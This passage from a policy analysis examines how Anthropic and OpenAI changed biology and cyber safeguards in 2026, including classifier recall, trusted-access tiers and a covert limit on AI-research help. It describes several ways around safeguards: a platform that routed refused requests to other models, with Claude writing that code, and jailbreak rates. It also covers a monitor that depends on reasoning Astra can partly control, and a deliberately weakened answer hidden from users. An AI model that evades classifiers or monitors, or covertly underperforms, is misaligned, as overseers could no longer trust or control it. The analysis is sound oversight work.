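Whether this counts as loosening depends partly on the starting point. After the August rewrite, the filter blocked far less than it had in June. But it still blocked whole fields of legitimate research, while Anthropic's classifiers in May 2025 had covered only a narrow range of weapons-related information. A record starting at the launch of Fable 5 would show only a relaxation, and Anthropic had said at launch that it hoped to narrow the filter as soon as possible.

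Anthropic had a better filter, as the separate-treatment hypothesis predicts, but it had also received complaints. The complaints give the common-cause hypothesis some support, because they suggest that annoyed customers can put pressure on biological safeguards as well as on rules about politics or sex. The strength of that support depends on whether Anthropic gave up any protection in response.

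### Telling a better filter from a lower bar

A false positive is a harmless request that a classifier blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. We can think of the classifier as scoring each request by how dangerous it looks, while the developer sets the score at which the system blocks a request.

If the developer only raises that cut-off, the filter becomes weaker. More requests of every kind get through, so false positives fall, but false negatives stay the same at best and usually rise. A more accurate filter is better at giving low scores to harmless requests and high scores to harmful ones, so the developer can block fewer harmless requests and still catch as many harmful ones.

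This example is hypothetical except for the 85 percent reduction in flagged requests, which comes from Anthropic. Suppose users send 1,000,000 biology requests to Fable 5, 200 of them harmful. The launch filter flags 950,000 requests, including 198 of the harmful ones. The new filter flags 142,500, or 85 percent fewer.

| | Launch filter | New filter, if more accurate | New filter, if weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
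| Requests flagged | 950,000 | 142,500 | 142,500 |
| Harmful requests caught | 198 | 198 | 100 |
| Harmful requests missed | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| Other requests flagged | 949,802 | 142,302 | 142,400 |
| Share of flagged requests that are harmful | 1 in 4,798 | 1 in 720 | 1 in 1,425 |

The weaker new filter lets through 100 harmful requests, compared with 2 for the more accurate one. The headline is the same in both cases, and users would not notice a difference, since the number of ordinary requests blocked differs by only 98 in a million.

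A developer could also report higher precision, the share of flagged requests that are really harmful, without showing whether its filter had become more accurate or weaker. Precision (last row of the table) rises nearly sevenfold with the more accurate filter, but it also more than triples with the filter that misses half the harmful requests, because false alarms fall so much. Recall, the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, distinguishes the two. It stays at 99 percent with the more accurate filter and drops to 50 percent with the weaker one.

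Real requests are also harder to sort than this. The "other" requests that Fable 5 flags include dual-use research, which Anthropic intends to block, so flagging them is not always a mistake. Anthropic should be able to shrink the safety margin with little added risk, since the requests in it are very likely harmless. But Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and a well-disguised request may fall inside the margin. The launch filter would probably have stopped such a request simply because it stopped nearly everything.

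An average can hide this kind of loss. Suppose 10 of the 200 harmful requests come from skilled attackers, the people most likely to succeed in building a weapon. If the new filter misses all 10 but catches the other 190, its recall is still 95 percent.

When Anthropic announced the August change, it reported the drop in fallbacks, named the subjects that would stay blocked, and said the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The word "generally" could describe either a more accurate filter or a weaker one. To show which it is, Anthropic would need to run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful and dual-use requests and publish the recall of each, with separate results for disguised requests. It would also help to know how many harmful conversations Anthropic's slower monitoring found before and after the change.

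OpenAI published such figures for ChatGPT agent. It reported that the first monitor recognised 96 percent of text about biology, and that the second caught 84 percent of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set of examples, which included jailbreaks that had worked on an earlier version. Without either monitor, the model responded safely to 88 percent of the prompts that biosecurity specialists had used to try to trick it.

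A rough estimate from these numbers is that between 2 and 3 in every 100 attempts would succeed if the layers failed independently. The model would give a dangerous answer to about 12 percent of such prompts, and the monitors would miss about 20 percent of those answers. The real figure could be quite different, because OpenAI tested the layers on different material and a skilled attacker looks for a request that defeats all of them at once. OpenAI's safety head says in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the company's detection needs "near perfection". OpenAI also bans users who keep trying, because repeated attempts make success more likely.

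OpenAI's outside testers found more weaknesses than these percentages suggest. The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven but acknowledged that others might exist. High recall on a fixed set of examples is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Anthropic would also need to show that its new classifier resists deliberate attempts to break it.

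Without such figures for Fable 5, the best guess is that the filter became more accurate and that any loss of protection was small. A filter that blocks high-school exam questions can be loosened a great deal before it allows anything dangerous, and Anthropic kept blocking the fields where a mistake would be most serious. The August change should not go on a list of weakened safeguards. It is also only weak evidence that Anthropic can withstand pressure from customers, because giving up an excessively wide margin was easy. A request from drug companies to open up toxicology to everyone would be a harder test.

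### Eleven months with the classifiers off

A week after announcing the new filter, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its biological safeguards that did not result from customer requests. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the disclosure, which appeared in a risk report published on 14 August. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

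The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging. Nobody could find the affected conversations later without going back to the raw transcripts. The contractors had been vetted by outside companies, many of which could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these companies.

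To find out whether anyone had taken advantage, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people sent to the models during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, 378 came from people whose job was to test the safeguards, and the other 62 came from elsewhere. This is fairly reassuring, though Sonnet 5 was acting as another automated filter and could have missed some high-risk transcripts.

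This lapse is evidence about Anthropic's competence, the other half of Adler's argument, rather than an example of a loosened safeguard. A company that loosens a safeguard on purpose accepts less protection in exchange for something else, such as revenue or happier users, and so reveals what it is willing to trade. The disclosure contains no sign that anyone at Anthropic decided contractors should have an unfiltered model.

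Anthropic's error is more troubling evidence of that kind than OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy, because Anthropic had prepared for this danger. It had a capability threshold for biological weapons, a set of tests and a purpose-built classifier, but one wrong setting still made the classifier ineffective on an entire platform for eleven months. A company can make ordinary mistakes even when its safety framework focuses on the danger.

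In August 2025, Anthropic made the weapons ban in its usage policy more specific. Its classifiers were off for contractors at the time, so an important biological safeguard was absent for 50,000 people. Anyone tracking only the published rules would have missed that absence and seen biological safeguards getting stricter throughout this period.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with Anthropic that the most worrying possibility is that similar gaps exist elsewhere. He writes that if someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them instead of finding a jailbreak. He points to another incident in which a few contractors obtained a key that let them have unrestricted conversations with Mythos Preview, an earlier and very capable model. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

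Mowshowitz also credits Anthropic for its candour. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad as these, but did not expect the company to reveal them all. This matters when comparing developers, because a company that searches for its own lapses and publishes them will look more careless than one that does neither.

A lapse can still reflect a choice, because a company that never has anyone check whether its filters are running has in effect accepted the risk that they are not. One incident does not show that Anthropic made that choice, but a second gap of the same size, after this warning, would be much stronger evidence that it did.

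### Verified access for life scientists

Screening people matters more when a developer gives some of them a less restricted model. Anthropic included this option in its ASL-3 protections in 2025, and would exempt an organisation from certain classifiers after checking that it was legitimate, had basic security and had followed the usage policy. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI planned a similar programme that would give vetted customers in areas such as biodefence detailed answers to dual-use questions while still blocking help with weapons. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research and drug discovery that OpenAI introduced in April 2026.

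Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but the company opened the strongest of them to scientists slowly. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, most biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to Opus models in August 2026, and an access programme for Mythos-class models, developed with the US government, had just enrolled its first participants. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said enrolment for scientists would open soon, and IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* described the verification programme as invite-only at that stage. By the time Anthropic published *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists could apply for the advanced capabilities.

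The programme relaxes a safeguard for the scientists it admits and leaves the filter unchanged for everyone else. The public classifier's recall therefore doesn't measure how safe the programme is. The relevant false negative is a dangerous applicant whom Anthropic approves. A useful report on the programme would include how many people applied, how many Anthropic turned away, and whether it later removed anyone. The contractor lapse is a reason to worry about wrongly approved applicants, because Anthropic had relied on other companies' vetting and much of it turned out to be weak.

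Trusted access may also help Anthropic keep the public filter strict. If virologists have another way to use the model, the company has less reason to unblock virology for everyone. This resembles the trade-off hypothesis, except that the company relaxes the safeguard itself for a few people instead of relaxing a content rule for everyone.

### The misuse cases of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The cases came from an investigation covering December 2025 to August 2026. The people were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm.

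In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. In another case, a researcher asked Claude to keep toxins' identities vague in progress reports for a national programme.

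Checking credentials is not enough, because a system that checked only whether an applicant was a real biologist at a real institution might have approved several of the people in these cases. Anthropic had to consider who was funding the work, where it would take place and what it would produce, and even then the purpose was often uncertain. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who finds it uncomfortable that companies make such "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

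The cases also offer some evidence about how well the classifiers work. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. The classifiers blocked this work on stronger models, so the researcher could use only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class. Anthropic estimated that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help. These older models had a less strict filter, but they were also less capable, so the protection may have been adequate for what they could do.

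When Fable 5's biology classifier blocks a request, Opus 5 answers instead. Anthropic says that Opus 5 has less biological ability than Fable 5, but it took only about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. If Anthropic keeps replacing the fallback model with better ones, users will get more help from each blocked request, even if the classifier's recall never changes.

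None of the biology cases involved Fable or Mythos models, which is good news but weak evidence about the August rewrite. Fable 5 had blocked nearly all biology for most of the time it had been available. The investigation could cover only the first few weeks of the new filter, and it could not include misuse that Anthropic had failed to detect.

The people behind the blocked grant application had been using a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developer built its own fallback, which sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The developer then changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if certain prompts reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the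 code because the developer had described the task as reducing over-refusal.

Anthropic's classifier worked here, but the researchers may still have got their answers elsewhere. Even perfect recall for Fable 5 would measure only what people can get from Anthropic's model. The public's protection also depends on how capable the more permissive models are.

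## Judging changes to cyber safeguards: who gets access and when release is held back

A security researcher and a criminal hacker may both ask an AI model to find flaws in software or to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. The researcher uses the exploit to prove that the flaw is serious and to check that a repair works. Developers often can't tell from the wording of a request which of the two is asking, so they rely on trusted access even more in cybersecurity than in biology. They can also hold a model back until they have better safeguards.

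### OpenAI's tiers of access

In May 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 at three levels of access. The public got the standard safeguards. Classifiers blocked fewer requests from vetted members of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme when they searched for vulnerabilities, analysed malware or tested fixes. A smaller group that defended critical infrastructure could also use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI intended it for work such as penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission.

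OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives two example requests that show how responses differ by access level. When a user asks for working code to exploit a flaw that is already public, the default model declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner, while the trusted-access version writes the code. When the user asks to try the exploit on a live website, the trusted-access version also declines, and only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber builds the tool. The user supplies only a web address, so the request doesn't show whether the site's owner has agreed. OpenAI has to establish that by vetting its customers and monitoring what they do.

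On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the public version's filters. Daybreak Red gives them models trained for cybersecurity, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. The earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber was more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to refuse less and to be better at tasks such as finding unknown vulnerabilities.

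OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the models on a set of advanced requests, including ones about bypassing logins and chaining exploits.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

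OpenAI measured how often a model responds, not how many of the answers would work in a real attack. The figure for Daybreak Blue is close to the public version's because GPT-5.6 Sol itself refuses most of these requests even with the filters off, which can make Blue look stricter than it is. On a different set of tasks, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Blue raised the same model's completion of proof-of-concept exploits from 5 to 90 percent. Both results are needed to judge how much a trusted tier permits.

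### Whether access by identity counts as loosening

Like Anthropic's programme for life scientists, these tiers relaxed a safeguard for the people admitted without changing the public model. A record of safeguards should therefore list the public model and the trusted tiers separately, because a single entry would make it look as if OpenAI had either been reckless or changed nothing.

The trusted entry did loosen between May and August. The share of advanced requests that the most permissive model completed rose from 57.3 percent to 95.0 percent, and the model also became more capable. OpenAI cited security researchers' complaints about persistent refusals as one reason for the loosening. It also opened the top tier to more people. In May, GPT-5.5-Cyber was a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, but by August any approved individual or organisation doing authorised work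 could apply for Daybreak Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike could also build the models into products and services for their own customers.

OpenAI defends this by arguing that attackers will soon have AI that can carry out whole attacks by itself, and that defenders have little time to prepare. If that is right, refusing to help a hospital's security team can also do harm. By its own assessment, OpenAI also kept GPT-5.6-Cyber below the Critical threshold. It asked more of the people it let in, too, requiring every individual member from September to have a hardware security key, a physical device that makes an account much harder to steal.

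The table gives some idea of how much a stolen account would help an attacker. An attacker with a Daybreak Red account would get responses to 95 of every 100 advanced requests, about 63 times as many as the 1.5 they would get with a public account. When OpenAI raised the top tier's response rate from 57.3 to 95.0 percent, it would have had to cut the number of hostile users in that tier by about 40 percent to keep the total number of responses they received from rising. Security keys might achieve that cut if the hostile users are thieves, but they don't stop a member who was dishonest from the start.

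As in biology, the numbers of members, rejected applicants and expulsions would help to reveal a leak, but OpenAI's May and August announcements give none of them. An expulsion for working outside the approved scope would also be informative, as would an attack that investigators traced to a trusted account. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for. The signs of widening would be membership growing faster than OpenAI's capacity to check applicants, or the public model giving help that only trusted members could get a few months earlier. In May OpenAI said it expected access to broaden as verification and monitoring improved, so growth in membership would be consistent with that statement if better checks came first.

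Vetting someone once also doesn't show that each task is authorised. A vetted penetration tester with a clean record may still claim permission she doesn't have. Anthropic found in its own tests that Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of the public Fable 5.1, accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. This is a problem because the model is for people whose work is legal only with permission.

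Anthropic has tried to reduce the problem by giving some customers the results of its strongest model without the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour happens when a user can steer the model directly. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product can have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs, but they cannot ask it to write an exploit. This widens access with much less of the risk that a stolen Daybreak Red account would create, although a stolen list of unrepaired flaws would still be useful to an attacker.

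### Fable 5's four categories

The choice is harder for the public model, because the developer cannot ask who is using it. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that this was less than three months after the company decided that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release of a Mythos model. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

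Anthropic trained Fable 5's cyber classifiers to sort requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
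| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing repairs, studying how malware works | Allow |

Anthropic's rule for finding vulnerabilities depends on what other companies' models can do. A flaw that only Fable 5 could find belongs in the high-risk category. Once several widely available models can find it, Anthropic considers it beneficial for Fable 5 to find it too, since defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about it. Anthropic applies the same reasoning in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021 but would get the lowest rating today because every scanner detects the flaw.

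This makes sense for measuring how much an attacker gains from one particular model. But it also lets competition weaken safeguards without anyone changing a policy. Each developer's release raises the level of help already available, which gives the others a reason to allow more. Even if every company applies its rule honestly, this is a plausible way that market pressure could affect catastrophic-risk safeguards, as the common-cause hypothesis requires.

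### From suspension to easing

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and that the model had then found several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the order, calls it an escalation in the government's use of export controls on AI.

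Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor and had reached only into the safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted ordinary coding and debugging more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after an absence of about 19 days.

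The episode counts as a tightening, but it is weak evidence of Anthropic's own willingness to be strict, because the government forced the suspension and the company repaired a weakness it considered slight while its best public product was off the market. The episode does show that outsiders can penalize a company over a cyber safeguard within days.

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and eased its cyber safeguards. Users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Near the top of its announcement, Anthropic summarised this as blocking 60 percent fewer false positives. Further down, it attributed the reduction to a more precise classifier and to allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. It did not publish how much each contributed.

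Only the first of these is clearly an improvement in the filter. Some of the newly permitted requests had been blocked only as a safety margin. But Anthropic's rules after the redeployment also aimed to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other models could not. In September, Anthropic announced no such limit, though scans of compiled programs without their source code, penetration testing and exploit writing would still go to a weaker Opus model. Anthropic therefore appears to have relaxed a catastrophic-risk safeguard for the general public on one valuable task, finding software flaws. It probably did not relax one when it rewrote the biology filter in August.

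I expect this change to weaken protection modestly for well-maintained software and more for neglected software, whose owners will not be scanning it for flaws themselves. Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and software owners need to find flaws before they can repair them. Anthropic also had outside organisations attack the new safeguards and found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe class. However, an attacker can use Fable 5.1 to find a flaw and then ask a more permissive model to write the exploit. The underlying model also had the strongest cyber abilities of any that Anthropic had released, so the company was allowing more uses of a more capable model.

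Anthropic was under visible pressure. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that the interventions had become a major complaint among developers, though it quotes no one at the company blaming competitors. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Observers also expected Anthropic to file for its stock-market listing that month. Anthropic had said in June that it was starting out conservative and would improve the safeguards over time, so customers sped up or reinforced a change it already intended to make.

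### Astra from warning to release

On the day that Anthropic eased its safeguards, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

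| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding | What it held back | What it added, restarted or released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | Isolated testing, stronger protection of model files, monitoring of all Astra agents |
| 18 August | No change | Many Astra workloads and the largest planned training run | Smaller-scale training under the new controls |
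| 28 August | No change | Some small experimental runs | A large training run for future versions |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Advanced cyber functions, except for a few testers | Judgement that the safeguards suffice for release |
| 3 September | No change | The same functions | Public release as GPT-6 Astra |

The two-week training pause that summer, which covered some of Astra's training, followed the Hugging Face break-in, not the Critical finding. Counting it as compliance with the threshold would overstate the framework's effect.

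OpenAI published its warning on 7 August, the day after concluding that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused only the work that did not meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that some Astra training and evaluation did meet them and had continued. The company estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which is a substantial amount for a safeguard that customers never see.

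OpenAI's experts then gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in, without offering any ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security firm, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never broke into a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used those results as an excuse to rate Astra only High, but it chose the stricter label.

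The public version helps with defensive tasks such as reviewing code but blocks the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI also trained the model to resist jailbreaks. In a test without classifiers, Astra refused 91.5 percent of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accounts that look risky get a version that refuses even more. A new monitor also watches Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop the model if it appears to be exceeding its instructions, but OpenAI concedes that a harmful action may happen before the monitor intervenes.

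Whether protection kept up with capability depends on the task. A crude estimate multiplies the share of jailbreak attempts that get past the model by the share of challenges it can solve. On Irregular's challenges, this gives about 6.2 successes per 100 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.2 for Astra. On a harder OpenAI test, in which models attack software resembling the kind OpenAI uses to contain them, Sol succeeded on 1 of 22 targets and Astra on 10, so the estimate rises from 1.9 to 3.9. These estimates leave out the classifiers and combine tests that used different material, so only the direction of each change is meaningful. Jailbreak attempts got past Astra about a fifth as often as they got past Sol, which more than offset Astra's greater capability on Irregular's challenges but not on the harder test. The remaining safeguards would have to make up the difference, and OpenAI reports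 that its reasoning monitor for misuse performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5.

### Whether the rule bound OpenAI

There is a good case that it did. OpenAI slowed its most advanced model when a rival was about to release one, and accepted delays to research as well as to a product. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 first, which an investor called "quite a flex". OpenAI also released less than it had built. Goryachev (2026), a commentator on AI governance, stresses that OpenAI was following a framework it had written itself and that no US law required any of this.

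That last fact can support the opposite conclusion. OpenAI wrote the rule, decided what would satisfy it and judged that it had done so. Its internal advisory group made a recommendation, its leadership accepted the safeguards as sufficient, and the full report behind that decision is confidential. The public release came only 27 days after the first warning. The formal designation delayed the release by two days at most, because OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier.

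The dispute centres on the word "halt". On a strict reading, all development of Astra should have stopped on 7 August until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI let compliant work continue while it was still strengthening its controls. It can reply that the rule did not yet strictly apply, because on 7 August it had only failed to rule out Critical capability, and that the new security requirements were the standard in question. Outsiders cannot settle this because they don't know when OpenAI finished specifying that standard or exactly what it contains.

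OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defends the release by arguing that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm and that the benefits of AI should be widely available. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that Astra would help defenders repair serious weaknesses but could make attackers more effective without proper safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the limits on access also prevent some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate defensive work.

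A month could be long enough, since a longer wait protects nobody once the safeguards are finished. The unfinished testing is more worrying. The UK's AI Security Institute had limited time with Astra and could not complete its tests of how well people can monitor the model when it works as an agent. It found that Astra had become better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and OpenAI's new monitor relies partly on that reasoning. Four private firms searched for serious jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria, which is reassuring about misuse but doesn't show how well people can monitor the model.

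On balance, the rule did constrain OpenAI, though loosely. It changed what the company built, what it released and when, but it did not make OpenAI wait as long as outside testers needed. The evidence that the threshold can withstand strong commercial pressure would be far stronger if the advisory group refused to approve a finished model and the leadership accepted the refusal.

### What the cyber decisions imply for the three hypotheses

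Cybersecurity supports the common-cause hypothesis more than biology does. In response to customers' complaints about refusals, OpenAI permitted more for vetted researchers in August, and Anthropic did so for everyone in September. Complaints had also led Anthropic to ease its ban on political content a year earlier, so the same kind of pressure can loosen both content rules and cyber safeguards. But the hypothesis also predicts that changes to content rules will give some warning of changes to safeguards, and here they gave very little. OpenAI became more cautious about erotica in March 2026, when it shelved its adult mode. Yet in May it gave selected users GPT-5.5-Cyber, a far more permissive hacking tool.

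Astra fits the separate-treatment hypothesis well, because OpenAI tightened its safeguards when test results changed. The tiers fit it too, since no content rule depends on whether a user has permission to attack a particular computer. Fable 5.1 fits less well, because although a more precise classifier is the sort of reason the hypothesis predicts, customers' annoyance should matter mainly for content rules. Together, these cases are consistent with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which developers use different tests for the two kinds of rule but feel some of the same pressure to relax them.

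Astra's release offers one suggestive piece of evidence for the trade-off hypothesis. OpenAI found the model less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects or to add judgemental caveats, and much more likely to refuse cyber jailbreaks. Both changes are in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but OpenAI attributes the stronger refusals to new training against jailbreaks rather than to anything it gained by making the model less preachy. Anthropic's transfer of staff to safeguards before the Fable 5 launch is no better evidence, because the company did not say that any of them had been working on content rules.

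## Judging changes to limits on autonomy and AI research

A user who asks Fable 5 about toxins or exploits can see when a classifier is triggered. Limits on autonomy are harder to observe because most of them apply on a developer's computers or while the user is doing something else.

Autonomy risk is the risk that AI will speed up AI research beyond people's ability to keep it safe, act without authorisation, or evade human control. OpenAI's safety framework tracks the first of these as AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes two threat models. In one, people rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and are capable of some subterfuge, and those systems do something that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. In the other, AI automates or dramatically accelerates the work of top research teams in fields such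 as energy, weapons development and AI.

Anthropic concluded that the first threat model applied to Mythos 5 and the second did not. It rated the risk of seriously harmful misaligned actions as very low, though higher than for its models before Mythos Preview. It also found that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. METR, an independent evaluator, reached conclusions consistent with Anthropic's. Outsiders can't check how fast Anthropic's researchers are working the way they can test whether Fable 5 answers a question about virology.

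Most of the safeguards, such as isolated test environments and monitoring of agents inside the company, are also not visible to the public. Customers mainly see the prompts in which an agent asks permission to act. The public record therefore has the most detail on permission prompts, which mostly protect the user, and the least on safeguards against mass harm.

### Fable 5's hidden limit

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a limit on help with building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them or the chips they run on. Anthropic disclosed in the first version of the system card that the limit would "not be visible to the user" (quoted by the AI blogger Willison, 2026). Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or slightly retraining it. Anthropic estimated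 that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

Anthropic said it worried that Claude would speed up other developers, whose models might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a classifier would also hinder people who ignored the terms.

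The backlash began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, who called it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Anthropic apologised and rewrote the system card within two days.

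| | Launch version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests targeted | Building frontier language models | The same |
| What the user gets | A weakened answer from Fable 5 | An answer from Opus 4.8, or a refusal with a reason for customers who connect their own software |
| Whether the user knows | No | Yes |
| Harmless requests caught | Very few, by Anthropic's account | Possibly more |

Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped concealing it, which gave up some protection. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard. A determined rival can now reword a request until Fable 5 answers it. Anthropic could also target the hidden version more narrowly, and it warned that false positives might rise with the change. The limit may therefore have become stricter for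 ordinary AI researchers and easier to evade for the people Anthropic most wanted to stop.

Ending the concealment also had a safety benefit. Developers test models for deliberate underperformance because a model that only appears to be trying is hard to oversee, and Anthropic had been about to build such underperformance into a product.

Critics clearly made Anthropic back down on concealment, but not on the restriction itself, which Willison wanted it to drop entirely. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* describes another complaint that did not change Anthropic's policy at the time. To run its new classifiers, the company stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it flags a violation, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of Fable 5 as a result.

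Keeping the restriction is still weak evidence that Anthropic will defend a costly safeguard, because this one affected very little traffic and hindered competitors. A heading in the system card refers to "competitive use safeguards". Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* suggests that the company was worried about rivals, especially in China. Mowshowitz accepts that its motives may have been mixed but considers them legitimate. The biology filter is a better test of Anthropic's willingness because it frustrates the company's own customers.

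### Coding agents that ask permission less often

Permission prompts also frustrated customers using coding agents, which write programs and run commands for users. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask before every command and file change. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic called this safe but acknowledged that users couldn't start a large task and leave it running.

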